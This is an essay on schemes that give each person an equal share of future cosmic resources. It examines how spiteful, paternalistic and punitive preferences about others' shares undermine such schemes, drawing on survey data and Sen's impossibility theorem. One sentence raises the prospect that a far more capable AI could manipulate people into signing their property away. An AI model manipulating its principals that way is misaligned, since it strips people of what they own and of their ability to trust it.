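# Equal shares of future resources when people care what others do with theirs

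## What is an equal-share scheme, and which preferences does it leave out?

An equal-share scheme divides the resources of the long-term future equally among people. These resources are the matter and energy that people could one day reach in the solar system and beyond it. Each person, called a shareholder, controls one part, called her share. She or an AI acting for her decides how to use it, within stated rules. Most such schemes come from writers on advanced AI, who expect machines far more capable than people to make distant stars usable. These writers doubt that people will ever agree on what to do with the resources, and equal shares don't require them to agree.

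An equal-share scheme is simple enough if people care only about their own shares, but many care about more than that. A vegetarian may want nobody anywhere to slaughter animals, a believer may want God honoured in every galaxy, and someone with an old grudge may want an enemy to be miserable. These are other-regarding preferences, meaning preferences about another person's welfare or conduct, whether kind or hostile. Some are also nosy, meaning they concern how another person uses her own share even though that use does not affect one's own.

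### From merging wishes to dividing resources

The usual point of comparison is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for an extremely advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want under those conditions. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because she would ask for it if she could see inside. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only on matters where most people's extrapolated volitions agree. It should stop a machine that turns people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but leave pizza toppings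 alone, because people would still disagree about them. The strength of preferences also counts, so a few people with a strong preference can outweigh many with a weak one.

People with different tastes in pizza can each eat their own, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. A galaxy is harder to leave alone because it stays empty unless somebody uses it, and many people would consider an empty galaxy a loss. An equal-share scheme treats galaxies like pizza by dividing the resources so that each person can decide how to use her own share.

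Vladimir Nesov described this idea briefly in a forum comment about combining different people's values. He wrote that whatever the right method is, the problem has an obvious "lower bound", which is to split the universe into equal parts, optimise each part for one person's preferences, and let the parts trade, so that what each person wants for the other parts also gets some weight. He thought this would greatly improve on the status quo even if people's values had little in common. His claim is modest in that he compares the scheme only with the status quo. The division alone does not address nosy preferences, so he relies on trade to deal with them.

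The replies immediately raised the problem of people who care what happens in other people's shares. One reader objected that an altruist might end up worse off than today if enough shareholders were selfish. Another participant noted that people who live to punish others would lose if their intended victims prospered, but added that no human is really like that. A third doubted that borders between shares would make sense at all, since future people might be parts of larger people. The answer to this last objection was to divide the resources once and for all among the people alive now.

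### ELYSIUM and its neighbours

The pseudonymous forum writer Roko (2024) gave a fuller design in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, short for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person gets a separate, non-overlapping utopia, and a personal AI, her Advocate, runs it according to her extrapolated volition. All utopias are subject to baseline rules, including bans on unwanted torture and on using one utopia as a weapon against another.

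Roko concedes that preferences about the whole universe cause difficulties, but thinks these preferences are much weaker than the direct wish to have a volcano lair to oneself. His evidence is that very isolated people need little policing, because most human conflict comes from proximity. That seems right about burglary and bar fights, but it is weaker evidence about religion or morality, where people have often cared a good deal about what distant strangers do. Roko himself expects shareholders to haggle over their rights in each other's utopias.

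Roko suggested a way to handle the haggling. If one person spends an amount of resources $R_c$ on some computation, anyone else may stop it by giving up an equal amount, and both amounts go to waste. Since both sides lose, both have a reason to negotiate first. Thomas Cederborg pointed out in reply that an equal share then doesn't protect its owner from people who dislike them and have resources they don't need. For example, ten people who need very little can give up nine of their ten shares to destroy everything that nine people they dislike possess, and live comfortably on the remaining share.

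*Stratified Utopia*, an essay of October 2025, allocates resources to values instead of giving each person one share. Mundane values (weekend parties, raising children, the admiration of one's peers) concern things near Earth and soon, and a human-scale quantity of resources satisfies them. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, call for as many resources as possible, even if they lie billions of light-years away. The mundane values therefore get the inner shells of the cosmos and the exotic ones get the outer shells. Earth becomes a recognisable world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out come very long lives, then virtual worlds, then minds that are not human in any meaningful sense. The outermost shell might hold no minds, only matter arranged to best serve some idealised value.

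This is appealing because an exotic value that is satisfied in proportion to resources would be 99 percent satisfied with 99 percent of the cosmos, and the remaining 1 percent can be enough to satisfy mundane values to 99 percent. An even split would satisfy the mundane values about as well but cut the exotic value to 50 percent. Most people hold both kinds of values, so one person can have a stake in both shares. The essay puts the chance of something like this outcome at only about 5 percent, though it argues that markets, bargaining and even war would probably push in the same direction, because each tends to give a resource to whoever wants it most.

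*Stratified Utopia*, though, depends on the two sides wanting different things, and sometimes they want the same things. Those with exotic values would still like to convert Earth too. Some mundane values are comparative, so a person who wants to outrank her neighbour may go after distant galaxies simply because the neighbour has some. *Stratified Utopia* replies that such people compete over price more than quantity, and that both would gain if they stopped competing.

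The proposals of 2026 again give shares to individual people. One is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends rather than predicts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved the division of galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too weird. A commenter on *In Defense of ASI Socialism* says the plan gives everyone an equal slice of the reachable universe, which they may sell. Very roughly, each person would get an Earth-sized piece of a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun), one star in the Milky Way and one galaxy. *Splitting the Sun Equally* makes a less ambitious proposal, to pay out the value of the Sun's output as a basic income.

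If people can sell their shares, the shares start equal but may not stay equal. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* would forbid all sales because, it argues, resources ultimately buy years of life. It cites the post-Soviet vouchers that ordinary Russians sold cheaply to a few buyers. UmamiCuboid, a forum commenter, objects instead to what the holders would do with their shares. Some might keep their part of the universe to have its new inhabitants worship them, and religious fundamentalists and other fanatics would get large parts of it. In UmamiCuboid's view, rules such as "no slavery, no torture" would not come close to fixing this. This reasonable-sounding objection is itself partly a nosy preference.

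Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways of sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence arrives. It likens the choice to an old dispute over whether to give the poor cash or food stamps. Equal shares are close to cash because recipients decide how to use them. A person with nosy preferences, who cares what her neighbour does with his share, would rather give him food stamps because they limit what he can buy.

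The essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* does build nosy preferences into the division. It gives people "bubbles" whose size depends on how much they have at stake. A preference about the whole universe has a weak effect in other people's bubbles where they are indifferent, and no effect where they object. If Ada wants blue skies everywhere and Ben has no view about his sky, Ben gets a blue one. This satisfies the nosy preferences that nobody objects to, but not the ones people would fight about.

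All these designs assume that people keep what they receive. *On Owning Galaxies* questions this, because a vastly more capable AI could find a way to make people sign their property away. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* adds that news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies, so any enforcement has to be local. These doubts are serious, but nosy preferences cause problems for equal shares even if enforcement is perfect.

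### A notation for caring about other people's shares

Write $x_i$ for the use that person $i$ makes of her share, and $v_i(x_i)$ for the value she gets from that use. Her total utility is

$$U_i = v_i(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\, a_{ij}\, v_j(x_j) + w_{ij}(x_j) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over everyone except $i$. The number $a_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ cares about $j$'s welfare, and the function $w_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ likes or dislikes what $j$ *does*, whether or not $j$ likes it.

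Both terms depend on $x_j$, but we can tell them apart by changing Ben's tastes while holding $x_j$ fixed. Suppose Ben fills his share with casinos, then comes to hate them but keeps them running. If Ada cares about Ben's welfare, her utility changes because $v_j$ has changed. If she only objects to gambling, her utility stays the same, because the casinos are still there and $w$ has not changed.

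A positive $a$ represents altruism. At $a = 1$, Ada counts Ben's welfare as much as the value of her own share. Altruism is the easiest case for equal shares, partly because an altruist can act on it alone by giving away some of her share. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* gives an example in which two people and two chickens start with a quarter of the resources each. Each person keeps 40 percent of that quarter, gives 40 percent to the other person and 10 percent to the chickens, and spends 10 percent on their house. The chickens, who care only about chickens, give nothing to the people. Each person ends with 20 percent of the total and each chicken with 27.5 percent. This unequal result comes from voluntary gifts made after an equal division.

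A negative $a$ covers spite, sadism and envy. An envious person might value both her own share and her lead over Ben. If she puts weight $e$ on the lead, her utility is $v_i + e(v_i - v_j)$. Dividing by $1+e$ gives $a = -e/(1+e)$, which stays above $-1$ however much she cares about her lead. A sadist's $a$ can be far below $-1$, because he may care about Ben's misery many times more than about anything in his own share.

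Paternalism and religious demands belong in $w$. They differ in what the person holding the preference would say in its defence. The paternalist says that her $w$ tracks Ben's true good: he enjoys the casinos, but they are bad for him, and he would agree if he understood himself better. That is a claim about Ben, and it can be false. If it is true, and if Ben's AI already follows his extrapolated volition, the casinos will close without any help from her. Her $w$ then does no work that an ordinary positive $a$ would not do. A religious demand may make no claim about Ben's good at all. Somebody who thinks that God is owed worship in every galaxy can grant that Ben is flourishing, and would go on flourishing, without it. (Many believers hold that worship is *also* good for the worshipper, and to that extent they are paternalists.)

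There can be danger even where $a$ is not negative. In the same exchange with Roko, Cederborg imagines a man named Bob who wishes nobody harm and would prefer a world without heretics or suffering. But Bob cares that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob's Advocate therefore sets out to hurt Steve, who is a heretic.

Roko's answer was a "cosmic block", under which Bob's Advocate would not know that Steve exists. This might well stop the Advocate from targeting Steve, but it does not remove the preference, because $w_{ij}$ depends on what $j$ does and not on what $i$ hears about it. If someone wants there to be no heresy, her preference is still unmet when heretics exist without her knowledge. Roko also noticed that a preference about people in general survives the block, since it is not about any particular person.

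The notation is simplified in two ways. First, $i$ cares about $v_j$, the value that $j$ gets from her own share, rather than $j$'s total utility $U_j$. With total utilities, two people who cared about each other would satisfy $U_1 = v_1 + aU_2$ and $U_2 = v_2 + bU_1$, which gives $U_1 = (v_1 + a v_2)/(1 - ab)$. That formula breaks down when $ab = 1$, because each person's utility would then keep raising the other's without end. Second, $v_j$ leaves out any minds that $j$ creates inside her share, because they hold no shares of their own. If Ada worries about how Ben treats the minds he creates, that worry has to be included in $w$.

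### What an equal share guarantees

Suppose Ada and Ben have one share each. Ada's best use of her share is worth 10 to her. Ben's share is worth 8 to him without casinos and 10 with them. Utility is zero when both shares are empty. Ada's total utility then depends on whether, and how, she cares about what Ben does with his share.

| Ada's attitude to Ben | $a$ | $w$ for casinos | Ada's utility, Ben plain | Ada's utility, Ben with casinos |
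|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Altruistic | 0.5 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Envious | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Sadistic | −2 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Objects to gambling on religious grounds | 0 | −30 | 10 | −20 |
| Fond of Ben, and paternalistic | 0.5 | −30 | 14 | −15 |

In the first row, Ada gets 10 whatever Ben does. This guarantee holds for any number of people. If every $a$ and $w$ is zero, each person gets at least the best that her own share can give her, whatever the others choose.

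In the other rows her utility depends on Ben, and in three of them it can fall below zero, which means that Ada would rather have both shares empty than live next to Ben as he likes to live. Even the altruist has lost her guarantee. If Ben somehow made himself wretched, at $v = -40$, she would drop to −10. A competent AI acting for Ben should prevent that, which is why altruism causes so much less trouble here than the rest. No such help is available to the religious objector, since an AI that serves Ben well will build the casinos. He gains 2 from them and she loses 30, and nothing in the division gives him a reason to care. (A gap that wide is an obvious opening for trade.)

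With more people, the problem can get much worse. Ada can count on at most the value of her own share plus, for each other person, the worst effect that person's conduct could have on her through $a$ and $w$. Suppose there are eight billion shareholders and Ada mildly disapproves of how nearly all of them live. If each one's conduct makes her worse off by one eight-billionth of her own share's value to her, the total loss cancels that value.

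That calculation assumes that disapproval adds up from person to person, but for many people it probably doesn't. *Stratified Utopia* describes mundane values as satisfied at a human scale, and mild disapproval of strangers may level off in the same way, so that eight billion casinos would bother Ada no more than a thousand. This helps her if her total disapproval stays low, but it doesn't help someone who minds intensely that a thing happens anywhere at all, because a single shareholder out of eight billion doing it is enough to upset her.

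## How common are such preferences, and would they survive reflection?

The damage that hostile and nosy preferences could do to an equal-share scheme depends on how many people have them and how strong they are. In ELYSIUM and similar designs, it also depends on whether the preferences would survive reflection. A shareholder's AI in these designs follows her extrapolated volition, so a grudge she would drop on reflection does no harm. Economists and psychologists have measured how common these preferences are now, mostly with small sums of money and questionnaires. People still disagree about whether the preferences would survive reflection, because nobody can yet determine a person's extrapolated volition.

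### Spite and cruelty

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let small groups gamble for real money and arbitrarily gave some players a bonus. Each player could then anonymously destroy part of the others' money by paying 2 to 25 percent of the amount destroyed. About 62 percent destroyed some, and richer players tended to lose more.

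Mild hostility is enough to produce this result. Suppose Ada pays $p$ to destroy one unit of Ben's money, and let $a$ be the weight she puts on Ben's welfare. She loses $p$ and gains $-a$, so she should do it whenever $a < -p$. Even at the highest price, 0.25, an $a$ just below −0.25 is enough, compared with −2 for the sadist in the table above. The bonuses also gave people something to resent. An equal division removes that grievance, at least until shareholders start selling or giving away their shares.

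In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed most other reasons for harming someone. Two players each received some money, and each could destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. Players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions when the victim couldn't tell whether a person or a random draw was responsible, but far less often when the victim could tell. When being nasty costs so little, very slight ill will is enough to explain it, and perhaps boredom is too.

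Questionnaires can ask about larger sacrifices, since the sacrifices are hypothetical. David Marcus and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, built a 17-item Spitefulness Scale and tested it on 946 students and 297 other adults. Men scored higher than women and younger people higher than older ones, and high scorers were also more aggressive and less prone to guilt. Such a scale can rank people by spitefulness, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of humanity is spiteful, because there is no natural cutoff score for counting someone as spiteful.

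Two figures often come up in arguments about Cederborg's fanatics. Over 16 percent of people would supposedly like to make some others suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20 percent would take a punch so that somebody they dislike gets two. Both appear in *What is malevolence?*, an essay on cruel and callous personality traits, and come from a public dataset that Moshagen and colleagues released in 2024. It contains answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to the D16, 16 statements meant to measure a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. Among them, 10.3 percent agreed with the hell statement and 6.4 percent strongly agreed. For the punch statement, which also belongs to the Spitefulness Scale, the figures were 13.4 and 7.7 percent.

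Taken literally, the punch statement has Ada lose 1 so that her enemy loses 2, which she accepts if $a < -1/2$. But the envious person described earlier, whose $a$ is $-e/(1+e)$, also accepts once she puts more weight on her lead than on her own share. So agreement doesn't distinguish a sadist from someone who badly wants to come out ahead. The hell statement is odder, because if $n$ people suffer as much as Ada does, she accepts when $a < -1/n$. With ten others, a mild $a$ just below −0.1 towards each is enough. I doubt that many respondents worked this out. Anyone who doesn't believe in hell gives up nothing by agreeing, and "some people" might mean a single person, such as an abusive stepfather.

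*What is malevolence?* is fairly careful about the limits of its survey data. The percentages are not weighted to match each country's population, single items are weaker evidence than a full scale, and perhaps 4 percent of the respondents were not sincere. The essay still expects people to hide such wishes more often than they invent them. It recommends collecting behavioural data and interviewing people about what they had in mind when they answered, and I think that is the evidence that's missing.

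In 2021, about 12 percent of respondents to the Socio-Economic Panel, a German survey, said they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong. On the website where more than two million people have taken the same kind of test as the D16, only about 3 percent score as high as someone who gives the "dark" answer to every statement. Those visitors chose to take the test, so they aren't a fair sample. Still, wanting certain people to suffer seems fairly common, perhaps one person in ten or more, while a general taste for other people's suffering seems much rarer.

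Sadism does exist, though. *Everyday sadists take pleasure in others' pain* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports two studies, led by the psychologist Erin Buckels, in which people with high sadism scores seemed to enjoy hurting others and would put in extra effort to make someone suffer. According to *What is malevolence?*, experiments also suggest that sadists care whether the victim is really suffering. An actor pretending to be in pain would therefore satisfy them only while they were fooled.

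Callousness is a different matter. About 12 percent of the D16 respondents denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. That suggests an $a$ close to zero, and under equal shares a person like that is a perfectly good neighbour, because she has no wish to interfere with anybody. (Minds that she creates inside her own share may have more to fear from her.)

### Interfering for someone's own good

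In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (2021) let some participants, called "choice architects", decide which combinations of earlier and later payments another person could choose from. The choice architects often removed the impatient options because they believed this would benefit the other person, although they could have given advice instead. They did this even when every payment lay in the future, so the temptation of immediate cash could not be the reason.

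The experiment suggested that choice architects wanted to bring other people's choices into line with their own ideals, rather than to ban what they themselves couldn't resist. Those who interfered in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

Most people seem to prefer gentler ways of influencing others' choices when these are available. In *Free to Fail?*, Björn Bartling, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2023) asked members of the American public whether to step in when someone was about to choose wrongly because they misunderstood their options. A large majority were willing to give the person the missing information, but only a minority were willing to take the choice away.

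This is encouraging for equal shares, since an AI that follows Ben's extrapolated volition already accounts for the missing information. The choice architects are harder to satisfy because they projected their own ideals onto others. But they too believed they were helping, and someone can want to punish people without believing that it helps them.

### Support for eternal punishment

In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of American adults said they believed in hell. But believing that hell exists doesn't imply wanting people to build one. Christianity and Islam both leave it to God to judge who goes to hell, and many believers think that all souls are eventually saved, or that the damned cease to exist.

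The best evidence on who would want to build a hell comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever; that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that they would create such a system if they could.

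Respondents counted only if they agreed, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said elsewhere that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. The share who met all three conditions was as follows:

| Statement | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
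| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These numbers are strange, but random clicking can't produce the whole result. Someone who clicked at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and pick "Forever", the last of eleven options, one time in eleven. Even if she always passed the 1 percent question, she would meet the conditions only about 4 percent of the time. However, a respondent who hurried through and always chose the most extreme answer could easily meet them, and one worry raised in the essay is that people read each question as "evil people: yay or boo?"

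The extra conditions made a large difference in Pakistan, where 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, 25 percent agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Perhaps some of those who agreed but didn't meet the other conditions liked hell as a deterrent that ideally nobody would ever enter. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani respondents had passed the checks, and the authors call this their least reliable sample. Stricter checks left 748 people across all six countries, and their answers were somewhat less punitive but similar overall.

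More than half of the respondents said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7 percent or more. Seven percent of eight billion is 560 million people, so these respondents were thinking of many people besides tyrants like Hitler and Stalin.

The wish to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25). It correlated at least as strongly with several statements meant to detect fanaticism, such as the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles whether or not people agree (0.37). Most of this punitiveness therefore looks more like a moral opinion than a taste for pain, which matters a good deal for whether reflection would remove it.

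Even if three quarters of these answers are worthless, roughly 3 to 6 percent of people would still hold the view. If the same were true of all shareholders, hundreds of millions of them would hold it, and a far smaller number may be enough to distort a bargain.

### Would extrapolation remove them?

Nesov, who suggested the equal split as a lower bound, expected people's extrapolated preferences to differ, but only within the range of what humans generally value. He doubted that a professed value far outside that range is really part of someone's preferences. If he is right, a professed desire for a galaxy full of paperclips is probably not a real preference, but a desire for punishment may well be, because wanting wrongdoers to suffer is one of the things humans generally value. People differ over who counts as a wrongdoer and how much suffering is enough.

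Arbital gives two examples of hostile wishes that would disappear on reflection. In one, you want revenge on the Capulet family but change your mind after someone talks with you at length about what revenge does to civilisations over time. In the other, you campaign to outlaw green shoes, believing your motives are kind, until you see a printout of your emotions and discover how bitter you are towards people who wear them.

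Both examples are plausible, but I think the Capulet one is much less convincing under equal shares. Revenge is bad for civilisations because the victims' relatives retaliate and the violence spreads until nobody is safe. If each family lives behind secure borders in its own part of the universe, a feud can't spread like that. Somebody who gave up revenge only because of its consequences might then want it again. The green shoes example doesn't have this problem, because what the campaigner learns about herself stays true wherever she lives.

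Cederborg objects that some punitive convictions rest on neither a mistake about consequences nor a hidden motive. In his example, Bob thinks that an ethical AI must punish heretics, but he doesn't base this on the good and bad effects of leaving them alone. He thinks an AI that could punish heretics and doesn't is unethical whatever good it does, just as a man who has committed a murder remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards. This reasoning has no step that new information could correct. Cederborg adds that the views behind Bob's conviction are common. Many people think that a bystander who could safely report a terrible crime and doesn't is a bad person, and many think that it matters who gets to decide the fate of the world.

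A critic in that exchange tried several ways to undermine Bob's conviction. One argument was that Bob wouldn't mind an AI that never punishes anyone if there were no heretics, so perhaps his objection is only a means to something else. Cederborg's examples suggest an answer. A firefighter has no duty to rescue anybody when nothing is burning, yet we blame one who ignores a fire, and the blame isn't a means to anything. The critic also thought that "heresy" might have no meaning once everybody knew the true cosmology, which seems to me a much better point. If Bob's God doesn't exist, heretics have nobody to offend, and Bob, knowing that, might no longer consider anyone a heretic.

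But it only works for convictions that depend on theology. Someone who thinks that torturers deserve to suffer isn't relying on any cosmology, and torturers do exist. Cederborg also considers what would happen if Bob learned that there is an objectively correct morality and that it conflicts with his own. Bob would change his mind only if he already cared more about being objectively correct than about punishing heretics. The critic put the chance that convictions like Bob's would not survive extrapolation at only about 20 percent, and added that this estimate wasn't very stable.

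When Cederborg raised the subject of such preferences under *Managing risks while trying to do good*, the essay's author replied that apparent values such as "heretics deserve eternal torture in hell" are largely a product of status games, and that people profess them because it earns them standing among their peers. The author thought there was a good chance that these are errors and not what the people truly value, but wasn't sure and would not want to rely on it.

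Cederborg answered by citing private diaries, where people have little reason to show off. In past centuries, people wrote long meditations on whether they themselves deserved hell, apparently without ever questioning that heretics did. He then qualified this evidence considerably. Other people sometimes read a diary while its writer is alive, and diarists may have been working themselves up into remorse that would convince others. Some of these diarists might find hell abhorrent after extrapolation, and two who sound just alike might end up with different views.

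Sadists may be more likely than Bob to change. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2023 study by Sharpe and colleagues in which people with strong dark traits disliked those traits less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint for likeability. Someone who dislikes her own cruelty might well get rid of it if she could change herself, and extrapolation gives her better self-control. But the same essay describes malignant narcissism, a disorder defined partly by sadism that the person is at ease with.

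*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that many fanatics reject the idea that knowing more should change their beliefs. For those who believe God has already revealed the truth, any revision is heresy. If asked what sort of people they wish they were, they may say more devout and more unwavering. The essay gives the example of a theocrat who is responsible for thousands of executions and has an AI that tries to serve his best interests. To tell him the truth, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and it isn't clear that he would want this.

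The attitude extends beyond theocrats. The essay cites the World Values Survey, in which 30 percent of Americans say they would stick with their religious beliefs where science conflicts with them. In Pakistan, over 90 percent say religion is always right in such conflicts.

I think this argument is partly about what "extrapolated" means. If the procedure gives a person true information whether or not she would have welcomed it, as Arbital's version does, then the theocrat's refusal to listen doesn't protect his factual beliefs. If it lets people choose which improvements to accept, he can keep them all. The essay allows that a procedure could insist on open-minded learning, and suggests winning over fanatics by telling them that if they are right, more knowledge can only prove it. But such a procedure can't guarantee the result. It should get rid of hatreds that depend on false beliefs,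 which may be most of them, but I see no good reason to expect it to get rid of every plain conviction that the guilty should suffer.

One reader of the survey suggested having the consistently punitive respondents talk at length with an AI that gently argues against eternal suffering, then counting how many keep their view. This test would be easy to run. It would fall far short of extrapolating their preferences, but it would at least separate respondents who hold the view from those who picked an answer without meaning it.

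### From small stakes to whole galaxies

Even if reflection changed nothing, it would be risky to assume that these measurements hold when the stakes are larger. Zizzo and Oswald's experiment involved small sums, and someone who enjoys wiping out a stranger's winnings may not want to ruin that stranger's life. What people say they want is even weaker evidence. Cederborg grants that some people who sound like Bob would back down if the choice were real, and that a few would abandon their whole moral framework for a reward as small as a nice cake.

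But small stakes can also hide a preference that would dominate at large ones. Suppose Ada has resources $R$, keeps $c$ for herself and spends the rest on a cause. Her own comfort has diminishing returns, while the cause does not, so she maximises

$$\ln c + h\,(R - c)$$

where $h$ is how much she cares about each unit spent on the cause. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/c = h$, or $c = 1/h$. If she owns less than $1/h$ she keeps everything. Beyond that point every further unit goes to the cause.

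Let $h$ be one millionth. With a thousand units, Ada spends nothing on her cause, and an experimenter would conclude that she doesn't care about it. With a billion units, she keeps one million and spends the other 99.9 percent on the cause. A preference too weak to detect in any laboratory therefore determines how nearly all of her share is used, which is very good if the cause is feeding the hungry and bad if it is punishing heretics.

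Whether this applies depends on whether the cause has diminishing returns too. A grudge against one man probably does, since there is a limit to what anyone can do to him, so it would take up a shrinking part of a growing share. A demand that no heretic anywhere go unpunished can absorb far more resources. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that moral preferences in general are like this, much as *Stratified Utopia* says of exotic values. It treats wanting so many resources as a normal part of caring about morality, not as a fault in itself.

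AI may also narrow the gap between what people say they want and what they do. Killing someone once meant getting blood on one's hands, and the crew of the Enola Gay probably could not have killed the people of Hiroshima one by one. The same essay points out that if an AI asks what you want and then does it, acting on a preference becomes about as quick and abstract as filling in a survey. This weakens the usual defence of alarming survey results, that nobody would really act on their answers.

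There may also be nobody who can punish a shareholder. In the discussion of *What is malevolence?* one commenter argued that most people become much crueller when nobody can punish them, and gave the English enclosures and colonialism as examples. Someone replied that power does corrupt on average, but that some people behave well even with enormous power. Abbink and Sadrieh's players, who destroyed far more when their victims couldn't identify them, fit the commenter's view. The enclosures and colonialism are less relevant to equal shares, because the landlords and colonists took things they wanted, and a shareholder with a galaxy has little reason to steal.

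Althaus expects abundance to change what people disagree about. If nobody needed a job and everything were affordable, people would have little reason to argue about how to create jobs or lower prices, but they would still disagree about what is worth wanting. He also thinks contests for status could become more common as scarcity recedes. If he is right, today's experiments with money mostly measure the kind of conflict that would fade.

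## Can everyone rule their own share and still get what all prefer?

Suppose some people still have nosy preferences after reflection. Shareholders could still reasonably ask that an equal-share scheme let each of them decide what happens to her own share, and that it never lead to one outcome when all of them would prefer another. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no rule can guarantee both for every set of preferences people might have, and his proof doesn't require anyone to be cruel.

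### Sen's theorem

Imagine a planner who has to rank possible states of the world from best to worst. A state is a complete description, down to the colour of each person's bedroom walls. The planner knows in what order each person ranks the states, though not how strongly she feels about them, and follows a fixed rule for turning all these rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists four conditions for such a rule:

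- Unrestricted preferences: the rule must work for any consistent rankings, including bizarre and hateful ones.
- The weak Pareto principle: if everybody strictly prefers one state to another, the planner ranks it higher.
- Minimal liberty (Sen's "minimal liberalism"): at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. Whichever of the two states such a person prefers, the planner ranks it higher, whatever anyone else thinks.
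- No cycles: the planner never ranks $q$ above $r$, $r$ above $s$ and $s$ above $q$. Every state in a cycle has another ranked above it, so the planner could never pick a best one.

Minimal liberty is meant for private matters. If two states differ only in whether Ada's walls are pink or white, Ada's preference should settle which is better. The condition is weak, since it gives two people one such pair each. Under equal shares, everyone is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in her own share, so any problem that arises under minimal liberty also arises under equal shares. The weak Pareto principle is also undemanding, since it covers only changes that everybody strictly wants, whereas an ordinary Pareto improvement needs just one person who gains and nobody who loses.

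For the proof, take four states, $q$, $r$, $s$ and $t$. Ada is decisive over $q$ and $r$, and Ben over $s$ and $t$. Because the rule must work for any rankings, it must work for these:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $t$ | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ |
| Ben | $r$ | $s$ | $t$ | $q$ |

Ada prefers $q$ to $r$, so the planner must rank $q$ above $r$. Both of them prefer $r$ to $s$, so $r$ goes above $s$. Ben prefers $s$ to $t$, and that pair is his, so $s$ goes above $t$. But both of them also prefer $t$ to $q$, which puts $t$ above $q$ and closes the circle:

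$$q \succ r \succ s \succ t \succ q$$

The argument still works with more people if they all rank the states as Ben does, because both unanimous preferences then remain unanimous. The two pairs may also overlap. If Ada and Ben are decisive over the same pair, the rule fails whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs share only one state, three states are enough for a cycle, as in Sen's example.

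Two men, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. In a retelling by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, and Prude thinks it less dangerous to read the book himself than to let Lewd read it.

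Lewd would love the book, and whether he reads it or nobody does is his business, so the planner should rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude hates the book, and whether he reads it or nobody does is his business, so the planner should rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". If the planner follows this unanimous preference, Prude has to read the book and Lewd goes without it. Sen thought this was a good reason to doubt that the planner should always follow unanimous preferences.

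### Two shares, austere or indulgent

The same conflict can arise between two shareholders. Suppose each share can be austere or indulgent. Ada, who is devout, gets 1 if her own share is austere and 2 if Ben's is. Ben, a libertine, gets 1 if his own share is indulgent and 2 if Ada's is.

| | Ben's share austere | Ben's share indulgent |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's share austere | Ada 3, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |
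| Ada's share indulgent | Ada 2, Ben 2 | Ada 0, Ben 3 |

Whatever the other does, Ada gets 1 more by keeping her share austere, and Ben gets 1 more by making his indulgent. So each follows their own taste and gets 1. If Ada made her share indulgent and Ben made his austere, each would get 2, but neither would switch alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better AIs don't help by themselves, because an AI that controls only Ada's share and serves her perfectly will still make that share austere.

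This is the Lady Chatterley story with one more outcome, in which both men read the book. Prude reading alone corresponds to the swap, and Lewd reading alone to free choice.

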